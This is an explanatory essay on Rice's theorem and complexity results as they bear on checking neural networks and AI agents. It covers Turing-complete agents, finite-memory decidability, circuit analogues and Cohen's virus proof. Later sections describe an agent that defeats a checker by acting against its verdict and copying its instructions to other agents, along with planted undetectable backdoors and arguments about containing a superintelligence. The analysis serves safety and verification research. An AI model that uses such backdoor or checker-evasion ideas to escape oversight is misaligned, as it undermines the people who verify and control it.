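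The tools only search, compare, delete and replace symbols, and they are the same for every Turing machine. The machine's rules are in the weights of the execution module. In Qiao and colleagues' version, the decision module reads the whole memory, so its context has to grow. It doesn't need to read the whole memory, because the short piece that the search tool returns already contains the state.

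Rice's theorem applies in full to these agents if their memory and running time are unlimited. An algorithm can build an agent that simulates any given Turing machine, and a Turing machine can carry out the agent's calculations. Unlike the result for recurrent networks, this result doesn't require numbers with unlimited digits.

Qiao and colleagues also compared agents with single calls to a model on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. The agent solved one operation at a time and kept the remaining expression in memory. Its tools did no arithmetic. On expressions with 30 operations, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Across all expressions, GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 72.9% with single calls to 83.4% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but other errors, such as badly formatted output, rose from 11 to 90. The theorem assumes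 that every step is correct, but these agents still made many errors.

### Is the network or the program around it Turing complete?

Schuurmans tried to have the language model do the computing. The surrounding program's parsers recognise only simple text patterns, which a finite-state machine could do. But Schuurmans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these parsers take over some of the model's work. For example, the model outputs an instruction to add 1 to *i*, but the program does the addition, and *i* can become arbitrarily large.

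A better test is to change one part of the system at a time. If a table with thirty entries replaced the 540-billion-parameter model, the system would still be Turing complete. Without the external memory, the system would be a finite-state machine. The network provides a finite set of rules, like the rule table of a Turing machine, and the memory is the tape, so Turing completeness is a property of the two combined. Cui and colleagues point out that if the surrounding program can run Python code, the system is Turing complete whatever the network does.

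Checking the network is therefore different from checking the whole system. With a fixed window and fixed precision, a single call to the network has finitely many possible inputs, so any question about its output is decidable. Schuurmans's check of the network is complete because it covers all thirty cases. But no algorithm can use this check to decide, for every starting tape, whether the whole system will halt.

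*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, draws the stronger conclusion that the risk of an agent with memory and tools taking a particular sensitive action can't be quantified in advance. It argues that such agents are Turing complete, so predicting whether one will take the action is equivalent to the halting problem. The equivalence holds for idealised agents in general, but not for every agent or every action. If the surrounding program has no way to make payments, or rejects every payment command, the agent can't make a payment, whatever its memory contains. Anyone can establish this by checking the program, without predicting what the network will do.

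Harm that results from a combination of steps is harder to rule out. An agent might save a password to a file and, thousands of steps later, email the file to a stranger. A check that examines each call separately may find nothing wrong with either step, because the email is harmful only if the file contains the password. To rule this out, a checker has to consider the network, memory and tools together, or the designer has to restrict the tools, for example by preventing an agent that can read passwords from sending email. If the agent can write and run its own programs, the checker has to consider those too.

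## Does the finite memory of real computers make Rice's theorem irrelevant?

Rice's theorem is about machines whose memory can grow without limit, and no physical computer has one. For a computer with a fixed amount of memory, halting and every other question about behaviour are decidable. But the general procedure for deciding them could take far longer than the age of the universe, even for a computer with 300 bits of memory. Complexity theorists have shown that many of these questions are still hard for finite devices.

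### Counting configurations

In the blog post *Rant*, Brice Arnould uses finite memory to dispute a popular belief, namely that mathematicians have proved that no program can tell whether another program on a PC will loop forever. The argument has four steps:

1. A computer with *b* bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ configurations. A configuration is everything the computer stores at one moment, including its place in the program.
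2. Suppose the computer is deterministic and closed, so that it uses no random numbers and receives nothing from outside after it starts. Each configuration then determines the next one.
3. If the computer hasn't halted after 2ᵇ steps, it has gone through 2ᵇ + 1 configurations, counting the first. At least one of them must have occurred twice.
4. After the second occurrence, the computer does exactly what it did after the first, so it repeats the same cycle forever.

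We can therefore decide whether the computer halts by running it for 2ᵇ steps. The same run shows everything the computer will ever do, including whether it ever produces a forbidden output. Only finitely many inputs fit into the memory, so we can also answer questions about all inputs, such as whether two programs compute the same function, by running the programs on each input.

An algorithm can often detect a cycle much sooner. One method runs two copies of the computer, the second twice as fast as the first, and reports a cycle when both are in the same configuration. Suppose a computer with three bits stores a number *x* from 0 to 7, replaces it at each step with the remainder when *x*² + 1 is divided by 8, and halts if it reaches 7. Starting from 0, it goes through 0, 1, 2, 5, 2, 5 and so on. After the slow copy has taken two steps and the fast copy four, both are at 2, so the computer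 will never reach 7.

### What the procedure costs

With *b* = 300 (less than 38 bytes), the limit is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. A computer that simulated 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about 5 × 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe to reach it. Cycle detection doesn't help enough. If the simulated computer jumped between its configurations as if at random, the first repetition would typically come after about 2 × 10⁴⁵ steps, which would still take four billion times the age of the universe. For a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, the number of configurations has about 19 billion digits.

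The checker also needs a lot of memory. Suppose a checker H correctly decides halting for every program that uses at most *b* bits. As in the proof for Turing machines, we can write a program Q that runs H on Q's own description and then does the opposite of what H predicts. Q needs only slightly more memory than H. If Q fits into *b* bits, H must predict correctly whether Q halts, which is impossible. So H needs nearly *b* bits or more. This means that no computer can run a perfect halting checker for all the programs that fit on it and still have a little memory left over, though a larger computer can run one for those programs.

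### The lookup-table objection

Decidability is also a weak claim if the memory size is fixed. Only finitely many programs fit into a given computer, and for any finite set of programs, a table of the right answers is a decision procedure. We know such a table exists without counting configurations.

This would be true even if the programs had unlimited memory. There are finitely many Turing machines with 748 states and two symbols, so some table correctly lists which of them halt on a blank tape. One of these machines searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, and knowing that the table exists doesn't help anyone find that machine's entry.

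The finite-memory argument goes further than this by giving one algorithm that takes any program and any memory limit *b* and works out the answer. No finite table covers the infinitely many such pairs, so decidability is a real result. The useful question is then how the required computation grows with *b*.

### Why halting with limited memory is PSPACE-complete

Suppose we want to decide whether a Turing machine M halts on an input *w* without leaving a given row of *n* tape squares. If M has *k* states and *a* symbols, it has *k* × *n* × *a*ⁿ configurations within those squares. *Space Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from Indiana University, uses a similar count to show that anything a machine can do in limited space, it can do in at most exponential time.

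The problem is in PSPACE, because an algorithm can simulate M on *n* squares and count the steps using a polynomial amount of memory. With ten states, two symbols and 300 squares, M has about 6 × 10⁹³ configurations, but a counter that goes this high needs only 312 bits. The simulation may still take an enormous amount of time.

The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. For any such problem, some machine M finds the answer using at most *n*ᵏ squares for inputs of length *n*. We can change M so that it halts if the answer is yes and loops forever if the answer is no. To get the answer for an input *w*, we pad *w* with blank squares to length *n*ᵏ and ask whether M halts without leaving those squares. Writing out this question takes only polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for halting with limited memory would solve every problem in PSPACE fast, including every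 problem in NP and determining who can force a win in many two-player games.

Researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but they haven't proved it. The slides list polynomial time, NP, PSPACE and exponential time, in that order, and each class contains the one before. Polynomial time and exponential time are known to differ, so at least one class in the list must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. If the memory limit is written in binary instead of as a row of squares, the problem becomes complete for exponential memory, and then it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

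Quantised recurrent networks have the same difficulty. Their layers can compute any logic circuit, and a fairly small circuit can carry out one step of a Turing machine with *n* tape squares. Deciding whether such a network ever produces a given output is therefore PSPACE-hard, whereas the corresponding problem for feed-forward networks is NP-complete.

The problem stays in PSPACE even if the network receives a new, unknown input at every step. This follows from Savitch's theorem, whose proof uses a recursive search for midpoints. Suppose a network has 300 bits of state, and we want to know whether some sequence of inputs can take it from configuration A to configuration B within 2³⁰⁰ steps. The algorithm tries every configuration M as a possible midpoint, checking whether the network can get from A to M and from M to B within 2²⁹⁹ steps each. It checks each half the same way, and after 300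 halvings only single steps are left. The algorithm stores one 300-bit midpoint for each halving, so about 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, are enough. But it may have to try all 2³⁰⁰ midpoints at each level.

### A Rice's theorem for circuits?

PSPACE-completeness concerns particular questions, such as halting, while Rice's theorem covers all non-trivial semantic properties at once. Since the 1990s, complexity theorists have looked for an equally general theorem about finite devices, mostly logic circuits with *n* input bits and one output bit. Every semantic property of these circuits is decidable because an algorithm can compute a circuit's output for all 2ⁿ inputs (Chapman and Williams, 2021, *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*). A finite version of Rice's theorem therefore has to replace "undecidable" with "hard".

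Some non-trivial semantic properties of circuits are easy to decide, so we can't adapt Rice's theorem to circuits just by replacing "undecidable" with "hard to decide". For example, we can quickly decide whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0 by running it once. The same property is undecidable for Turing machines, because the run may never end.

*Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory* (Borchert and Stephan, 1996) avoids this counterexample by considering only *counting properties*, which depend solely on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Two examples are "at least one input makes the circuit output 1" and "the number of such inputs is a perfect square". The paper proves that every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard, where UP is the class of NP problems whose "yes" instances have exactly one certificate each.

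Perfect squares illustrate the main idea. For any non-trivial property of whole numbers, there is some pair of consecutive numbers where one has the property and the other doesn't. For perfect squares, 4 and 5 are such a pair. Now suppose a circuit D outputs 1 on at most one input, and we want to know whether it ever does. We can build a new circuit with one extra input bit. If this bit is 0, the new circuit does what D does, and if it is 1, the new circuit outputs 1 on exactly four inputs. In total, the new circuit outputs 1 on four inputs if D never outputs 1, and on five if D does so once. A fast way to tell whether this total is a perfect square would therefore give a fast way to tell whether D ever outputs 1.

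Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, strengthened the result from one certificate to any constant number. They also showed that non-trivial counting properties can't all be SPP-hard unless an unlikely relation between complexity classes holds. SPP is a larger class in which the number of certificates is either a certain easily computed number or one more. But a counting property is SPP-hard if it holds for infinitely many numbers and fails for infinitely many, and a polynomial-time machine can certify this. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) reports that Lane Hemaspaandra and Mayur Thakur later obtained a version with NP-hardness.

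Like Rice's theorem, these theorems cover a whole family of properties, but the family is narrow. Most requirements on a system concern which inputs lead to which outputs. Counting properties include "no input leads to a forbidden output", but not "no input from this region leads to a forbidden output" or "similar inputs get similar outputs".

### Does reading the code help?

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) took another approach in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper on making a program's code unintelligible without changing what the program computes. They kept all semantic properties but counted a property as trivial if it can be decided efficiently by running the circuit, without reading it. The output on the all-zero input is trivial in this sense. They conjectured a "Scaled-down Rice's Theorem": if a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can decide a semantic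 property by reading the circuit, another such algorithm can decide it by running the circuit on chosen inputs, knowing only the circuit's size.

A proof of the conjecture, which researchers now call the *Black-Box Hypothesis*, would settle whether P equals NP, the most famous question in complexity theory. Suppose a circuit with n input bits outputs 1 on either a single input or none. Someone who can only run the circuit may have to try nearly all 2ⁿ inputs to find out which. If the hypothesis is true, reading the circuit doesn't make this problem feasible either, so P ≠ NP.

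Disproving the hypothesis may also be hard. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that certain kinds of counterexample would yield circuits of less than exponential size for deciding whether a given circuit ever outputs 1. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false only if that problem is easy. Chapman and Williams still described the hypothesis as a major open problem in 2021.

Barak and colleagues did refute a more general version, in which the algorithm has to be right only about circuits of a certain kind. Their refutation assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. The refutation uses the fact that programs can take other programs' code as input. In a simple case, program C outputs a secret number β if its input is a secret password α, and 0 otherwise. Program D tests whether a program it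 is given outputs β on input α. Someone who can only run C and D will almost never guess α, so C looks as if it always outputs 0. Someone who has the code can give C's code to D and get the answer "yes". Barak and colleagues built single circuits with a similar weakness.

Chapman and Williams proved versions of the hypothesis for very weak checkers. One type consists of polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, where each gate can have any number of inputs. These checkers can't determine whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For any row *y*, we can write a circuit that counts the 1s in *y* and then behaves like a circuit with the property if the count is odd, or like one without it if the count is even. A checker for the property would therefore determine whether the count is odd. This is the proof of Rice's theorem on a small scale, with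 counting in place of running M on *w*. So these checkers can't decide any non-trivial semantic property of general circuits, not even what a circuit outputs when every input is 0. Checkers that run on ordinary computers are much stronger, so the result doesn't apply to them.

Verification tools for neural networks depend on reading the weights. They could still be useful if the Black-Box Hypothesis were true, because the hypothesis concerns methods that have to work for every circuit.

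### Systems that run in cycles

Another family of results concerns how a finite system changes over time, which is closer to the original question about halting. An *automata network* has a fixed number of parts, each with finitely many states, and a circuit computes all the new states from the old ones. One example is a recurrent network that receives no input and whose neurons are either on or off. We can draw an automata network's behaviour as a graph with one point for each configuration and an arrow from each configuration to the next.

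*Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (Goubault–Larrecq and Perrot, 2025) presents a general theorem about such graphs. It covers every property that can be expressed in *monadic second-order logic*, whose formulas can refer to configurations, sets of configurations and the arrows between configurations. If infinitely many of the possible graphs have the property and infinitely many lack it, deciding from the circuit whether its graph has the property is NP-hard or coNP-hard.

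The proof is short for one property, the existence of a fixed point, which is a configuration that never changes. Given a logical formula, we can build a network whose configurations each assign true or false to every variable and include one extra bit. If the assignment makes the formula true, the network leaves the configuration unchanged. Otherwise, it flips the extra bit. A fixed point exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard. The general proof similarly attaches one piece of graph for each possible assignment, with the pieces chosen so that a single solution changes whether the whole graph has the property.

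Some properties are harder than this. Deciding whether every starting configuration eventually leads to the same fixed point is PSPACE-complete. But there is no theorem that all non-trivial properties are that hard. *Foundations of block-parallel automata networks* (2025) studies networks that update in a different order, for which reachability is PSPACE-hard. In these networks, deciding whether two different configurations can lead to the same next configuration is much easier if PSPACE is larger than NP and coNP, as most researchers believe.

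The theorem also needs conditions on the graphs. When a configuration can have several successors, Gamard, Guillon and colleagues (2023), in *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs*, require infinitely many roughly tree-like examples and counterexamples of the property. They show that without this condition the rule fails, under a reasonable complexity assumption. Finite versions of Rice's theorem therefore exist, but each covers particular kinds of property, and none is both as general and as strong as the original.

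### One program on one computer

All these hardness results describe how the computation required grows over an infinite series of problems. Arnould correctly objects that such growth proves nothing about how long a perfect antivirus program would need to check a file someone has just downloaded. Complexity theory can't assign a difficulty to a single program, for the same reason that a problem with only one instance is always decidable.

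Many individual programs are also easy to analyse. For example, a program that counts down to 0 always halts, and the proof takes one line whether the starting number has 8 bits or 8 billion. Arnould notes that people, whose lives and memories are finite, often work out whether real programs halt. They do this by finding a reason why the program must finish, not by going through 2ᵇ configurations, and programmers usually write code for which such a reason exists.

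Engineers can also reduce the computation needed by using bounded model checking, which looks for errors only within a set number of steps. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) describes undecidability as an asymptotic result, meaning that it concerns what happens as programs and running times grow without limit. If the number of steps and the number of states are both limited, exhaustive search decides every semantic property.

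But a particular small program can be very hard to analyse too. For example, a program could apply SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, to every 256-bit string in turn, halting if a result is all zeros and starting again if no string gives that result. It would need only a few thousand bits of memory. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the program has about a 63% chance of halting. Because its memory is finite, an algorithm can determine whether it halts, but trying up to 2^256 strings is infeasible, and no publicly known method would be much faster.

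### When the memory can grow

Arnould also argues that computers have gained memory over the years but that it has been finite at every moment. This is also true of a Turing machine, which has used only finitely many tape squares at any moment. The configuration argument requires the stronger condition that memory stays below some limit *b* that we know in advance.

For many devices the memory limit is clear. *Space Complexity* defines a machine's computation space as the space it can write on, so a phone's space is its local memory and not the entire internet. A phone that uploads files therefore has more space than its local memory, and an AI agent that can rent storage has as much as its budget allows. If the provider limits the account to one terabyte, the number of bits *b* is about 8 × 10¹², and every question about the closed system is decidable again. But the limit doesn't help anyone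 predict the agent, because nobody could check all 2ᵇ configurations.

A system that exchanges data with the outside world can return to an earlier configuration without being stuck in a loop. A chatbot that clears its memory after every conversation keeps returning to the same configuration, but the next user may write something new. Even so, if the chatbot's memory has a fixed limit, an algorithm can decide whether any sequence of messages would make it produce a forbidden output. The algorithm builds a graph with an arrow from each configuration to the next for every possible message, then searches it.

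If the search finds no such sequence, the system is safe in every environment, including one with unlimited memory. If it finds one, we still have to determine whether the actual environment will ever send those messages. This can be undecidable if the environment can store any amount of data and return it later, as in Schuurmans's system, where a language model with a fixed context window uses external memory to simulate a Turing machine.

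### Choosing an idealisation

Neither a Turing machine nor a finite-state machine describes a computer exactly. A program that starts with *n* = 1 and adds 1 until *n* equals 0 never halts if whole numbers are unlimited. On a computer that stores *n* in 32 bits and returns to 0 after the largest value, it halts after 4,294,967,295 steps. An engineer needs the finite model in this case to know what the real program does, just as a verifier of quantised networks must account for rounding.

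In other cases the unbounded model is more useful. A programmer who writes a sorting program wants it to work for lists of every length, and proving that it does is usually much shorter than checking every list that fits into a particular computer. The proof also remains valid on a computer with more memory, provided that the program doesn't run out of it. But Rice's theorem applies to the unbounded model, so no method can find such a proof or a counterexample for every program.

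A third option is to describe each feasible computation as a finite circuit. The textbook chapter *Code as data, data as code* discusses the thesis that such circuits can compute everything that is feasible to compute in the physical world. On this view, the relevant question about a proposed checker is how many gates it would need, and the theorems about counting properties and automata networks are more relevant than Rice's.

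Whether to model a system with finite or unlimited memory depends on which parts of the system can change. A quantised recurrent network on a single chip has fixed weights and a fixed number of bits, so a finite-state machine describes it well. If an agent writes files and can obtain more storage, its disk size can change, and a model with unlimited memory describes what its program can do on a disk of any size.

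## Does the impossibility of a perfect virus checker carry over to neural networks?

Fred Cohen proved in 1984 that no program can identify every computer virus without error, and people sometimes cite his proof to argue that nobody can check neural networks either. The proof applies to a network used as the checker, but not to a fixed feed-forward network being checked, because such a network generally can't run a checker on itself. The closest equivalent to virus detection for these networks is finding a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour, which is decidable but probably harder than checking robustness.

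### Cohen's contradictory virus

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The paper's simplest example picks a program file at random and reads its first line. If the line isn't "1234567", the virus attaches itself to the beginning of the file. When someone later runs that program, the virus runs first and infects another file.

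Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already given the impossibility proof:

1. Suppose a program D takes the text of any program, always halts, and correctly outputs "virus" or "clean".
2. Write a program CV that runs D on CV's own text.
3. If D outputs "clean", CV infects another program. If D outputs "virus", CV infects nothing.
4. So if D outputs "clean", CV is a virus, and if D outputs "virus", CV isn't one. D is wrong either way, and no such D can exist.

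This is the usual proof for the halting problem with infection in place of halting. It works only if CV can do three things:

- CV has to run the checker, so it needs a copy of D or access to one, with enough time and memory for D to finish.
- CV has to refer to its own text. On most computers a program can simply read its own file. Even without files, Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that for any program with two inputs, there is a program *e* that does on input *x* what the original does on *e* and *x*. Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion (2006), in *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective*, build their whole theory of viruses on this theorem.
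- CV has to act on the answer, by infecting a file in one case and not in the other.

Where one of these is missing, Cohen's argument fails, but another proof may still work. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a proof in which the suspect program never runs the checker. The proof takes any program P and redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of the files, which the computer deletes when P finishes. It then adds an instruction at the end that infects a real file. The new program is a virus exactly when P halts, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. The redirection is necessary because P might itself be a virus that never halts.

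Cohen also pointed out that the result doesn't rule out detecting a particular virus. A scanner can catch the example above by looking for "1234567" in the first line. If the virus writer then changes the mark to "123456", the scanner needs an update.

### Spreading is an action

Rice's theorem is about the function that a program computes, and infecting a file isn't part of that function. Two programs can return the same output for every input while only one changes other files. Whether a program can infect anything also depends on the computer it runs on. Diomidis Spinellis cites Cohen's results that every finite string of symbols is a virus on some machine, and that on some machines no string is a virus.

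*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a version of Rice's theorem for the sequence of actions that a program performs on each input, whether or not the program halts. Any property that depends only on these sequences, such as "never deletes a file", is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related theorem, about which properties a procedure can confirm, to observable behaviour outside the input–output function.

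But even this version doesn't quite cover viruses. Suppose we add an unused line to a virus without changing what it does. The new program still writes the old program's text, which no longer matches its own. If a virus has to copy itself exactly, the old program is a virus and the new one isn't, even though they do the same thing. Cohen's definition allows altered copies, but then someone has to specify which alterations count.

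Whether detection is possible also depends on how a virus is defined. Bonfante and colleagues describe each kind of virus by a rule for combining a virus with a program into an infected program. For some rules, no algorithm can decide which programs are viruses, but for others an algorithm can, in one case trivially, because every program counts as a virus. Rice's theorem applies directly only when they ask which programs *behave like* an infected one, because that question is about the function a program computes.

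A broad definition also includes useful software. By Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, and so is a program that asks users for permission, compresses their program files and attaches itself to each of them.

### Known viruses that mutate

Real scanners mostly look for known viruses on a known type of computer. If the virus never changes, this is a fast text search. Spinellis studied viruses of bounded length that change whenever they copy themselves, and concluded that identifying them reliably is NP-complete.

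The proof constructs a virus that tests a logical formula as it spreads. Each copy contains a counter and a flag. To make the next copy, the virus reads the binary digits of the counter as true/false values for the variables, sets the flag to true if they make the formula true, and adds 1 to the counter. Once the flag is true, it stays true. For the formula (*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀, the copies develop as follows:

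| Counter | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

Suppose a scanner finds a file with the counter at 4 and the flag true. This file is a descendant of the original virus exactly when the formula has a solution. A scanner that always identified descendants correctly and quickly would therefore solve an NP-complete problem quickly.

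For this family of viruses, a solution to the formula serves as a certificate, so the problem is in NP. Identification is even harder if a virus can mutate by any rule that is fast to compute. Each copy could then store the tape of a Turing machine with limited memory, and each mutation could carry out one step of that machine, so deciding whether one version ever turns into another would be PSPACE-complete.

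Spinellis also describes an easy workaround, in which a scanner reports every file that contains this mutation rule, whatever its counter and flag. This scanner runs in time proportional to the file's length. It makes mistakes only on files that look like the virus but don't descend from it, and users would probably tolerate those mistakes.

### A network as the checker

Many developers would like to use neural networks to judge whether programs are safe. A classifier always gives an answer, and so does a language model with a limit on the length of its output. An ordinary computer can run either of them, so the same theorems apply to them as to any other checker. If the network takes programs of any length as input, it must be wrong about at least one program.

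Cohen's argument still applies to a real network, even though the network accepts inputs only up to some length and a table of correct answers for those inputs exists. Cohen's program can be short enough to fit within that limit. If the network is the virus scanner installed on a computer, a program can call it with a single instruction, give it the program's own file to check, and do the opposite of what the verdict predicts. The network will be wrong about this program even with the full program as input. Updating the scanner doesn't help if the program calls whichever scanner is installed. Random answers don't help either, because a program with access to the weights can calculate which verdict is more likely and do the opposite, which makes the network wrong at least half the time.

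None of this determines how often a checker errs. As Evans notes, a detector that flags every program never misses a virus. Networks can do well on programs that nobody wrote to contradict them. *CWM* (2025), a paper presenting a language model for research on code, tested models on a related undecidable problem, whether a program halts on every input. The test programs came from collections used to evaluate verification tools. The models had to answer that the program always halts or name an input on which it runs forever. When allowed to reason first, the two best models were right about 94% of the time on the first attempt. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) examines whether language models can match specialised verification tools on this task.

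### A network as the suspect

An algorithm can decide which outputs a feed-forward ReLU network can reach, so Cohen's argument must fail when such a network is the thing being checked. It fails because the network can't run the checker on itself.

Suppose we try to build a network N that contains a checker D, gives D a list of N's weights, and produces a forbidden output only if D outputs "safe". D needs an input for every weight on the list. But N contains D, so N has at least one weight for each of D's inputs, plus the weights in its other parts, and the list is always too long for D to read. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) makes a similar point about networks that output their own weights, since every output neuron needs at least one additional weight.

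A network can avoid this problem if its weights follow a pattern with a short description. *Neural Network Quine* (2018), for example, trained networks to predict their own weights through an indirect encoding, though *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* objects that such networks depend on outside machinery to reproduce. If D can read short descriptions, N may be able to give D a complete description of itself. Cohen's argument then proves only that D is wrong about some network of N's size. It doesn't rule out a larger checker, such as one that tries every on/off pattern, which can take far more computation than the network could do in one pass.

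A feed-forward network also can't act on its own. It turns numbers into other numbers, and only a surrounding program can write them to a file. Cohen noted in 1987 that a system that only displays files can't become infected, even if its users share information freely. Similarly, a network with fixed weights can't infect anything if its output only appears on a screen.

The argument does apply to recurrent networks with exact arithmetic, at least for forbidden outputs. These networks can simulate every program, including one that runs a checker on its own description and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A recurrent network with a fixed number of bits can do this only if the checker fits into its memory, and a checker that is right about all networks of that size doesn't fit.

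An AI agent with tools can meet Cohen's conditions more easily, because it can keep everything it needs in ordinary files. Suppose its instructions are to run the checker on its complete configuration, including the instructions themselves, then copy the instructions into another agent's files if the verdict is "clean" and stop otherwise. If the agent follows the instructions correctly, the checker is wrong about it. The network only has to call tools and follow a short procedure, so it doesn't have to contain the checker or a copy of its own weights.

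Denying agents access to the checker would stop this agent, but it wouldn't make a perfect checker possible, since Evans's proof doesn't depend on that access. Preventing agents from writing to each other's files would work, because none of them could then spread this way.

### Finding a hidden trigger

A feed-forward network can contain behaviour that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal, even though it can't consult a checker. Someone who trains a network or supplies its training data can plant a *backdoor*, which makes the network give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a *trigger*. The network works normally on other inputs. For an image classifier, the trigger may be a small patch of pixels with particular values.

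Wurm turns the search for such a trigger into a decision problem. An instance consists of a ReLU network, the position of the patch, a finite list of values that each pixel in it may take, a region of inputs and a target class. The question is whether some way of filling in the patch makes the network choose the target class for every input in the region. Wurm proves that this is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It is one level above checking robustness because it involves both "there is" (a patch) and "for all" (inputs), while robustness involves only "for all".

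A robustness verifier can test one candidate patch, but there may be a huge number of candidates. Nine pixels with 256 possible values each allow 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, different patches. A better search may skip most of them, but no method can solve every instance with a polynomial number of calls to the verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most researchers consider unlikely.

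If the pixels can take any real value, rather than only values from a finite list, the problem is still no higher than the second level, but nobody has proved that it is as hard. Many detection methods search over real values because this lets them improve a candidate trigger in small steps. Wurm constructs a network for which such a search finds a trigger that no permitted patch could contain. This may help explain why these methods sometimes report triggers that nobody planted.

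Wurm's definition doesn't exactly match what people mean by a backdoor. A network that puts every image in the target class has a trigger by this definition, while a planted trigger that works on 99% of images doesn't count. The definition also doesn't depend on whether anyone planted the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study deliberate planting. Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which shows how to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. They prove two theorems about whether the bank can find out:

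- If one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor with any training procedure, and no efficient algorithm can detect it just by running the classifier.
- If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, then for one type of network with a single hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even with full access to the weights.

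These theorems rule out efficient detection, but they neither imply Wurm's theorem nor follow from it. Wurm's theorem concerns the worst case, so the hard instances may be networks that nobody would ever train, and every backdoor that attackers plant in practice could still be easy to find. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues concern the networks that a particular procedure for planting backdoors typically produces, and they depend on cryptographic assumptions. They don't show how hard the worst case is, so they can't place the general problem at the second level of the hierarchy. The backdoors also differ, in that Wurm's trigger is one patch that forces the same class on every input, while the secret key lets its holder change the answer for any given input by altering that input slightly.

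Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a certain class of deep feed-forward networks, even a detector with unlimited computing power can't distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones by more than a small margin. Their backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs with almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. Given enough time, an exhaustive search would find them in both kinds of network. The result is consistent with the decidability of feed-forward networks, because an algorithm can still decide from the weights whether such a pair exists. The weights may not be enough to determine whether someone planted the pair, since that depends on how the network came to have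 those weights.

Sometimes a user can remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The three calculations are all correct in more than half of the attempts, so repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair.

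They prove that similar methods remove backdoors from machine-learning models if the correct answers are close to a suitable kind of function, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The methods need no assumptions about the model itself. But *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a different game between an attacker and a defender, and proves that an efficient defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to hide how a program works.

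## What does the theorem imply for proving an AI system safe?

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides, for every program, whether it is safe, but not a proof that one particular system is safe. Several published arguments draw stronger conclusions from the theorem, and each has three gaps. The theorem is about all programs, while a developer needs to check only one system. It covers properties of the function a program computes, which don't include harm in the world. It also applies to devices that can simulate every Turing machine, which many AI systems can't do.

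### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known argument concerns a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program R, given the state of the world D, would harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that is always right. To prove that none exists, they define a program HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I:

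1. Run T on I.
2. Carry out HarmHumans(), an operation that harms people.

HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so the procedure Harm would solve the halting problem. The proof of Rice's theorem uses the same construction.

To apply this result to a superintelligence, "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that the superintelligence's program can simulate a universal Turing machine and that its programming language includes HarmHumans(). The paper concludes that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

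The proof about HaltHarm is correct, but the assumption is too weak to support the conclusion. For example, a program R that simulates whatever Turing machine D describes and then prints the result can simulate a universal machine. Its language may include HarmHumans(), but R never calls it, so the correct answer to Harm(R, D) is "no" for every D. Harm becomes undecidable only if the system lets the outcome of arbitrary computations determine whether it does harm, as HaltHarm does.

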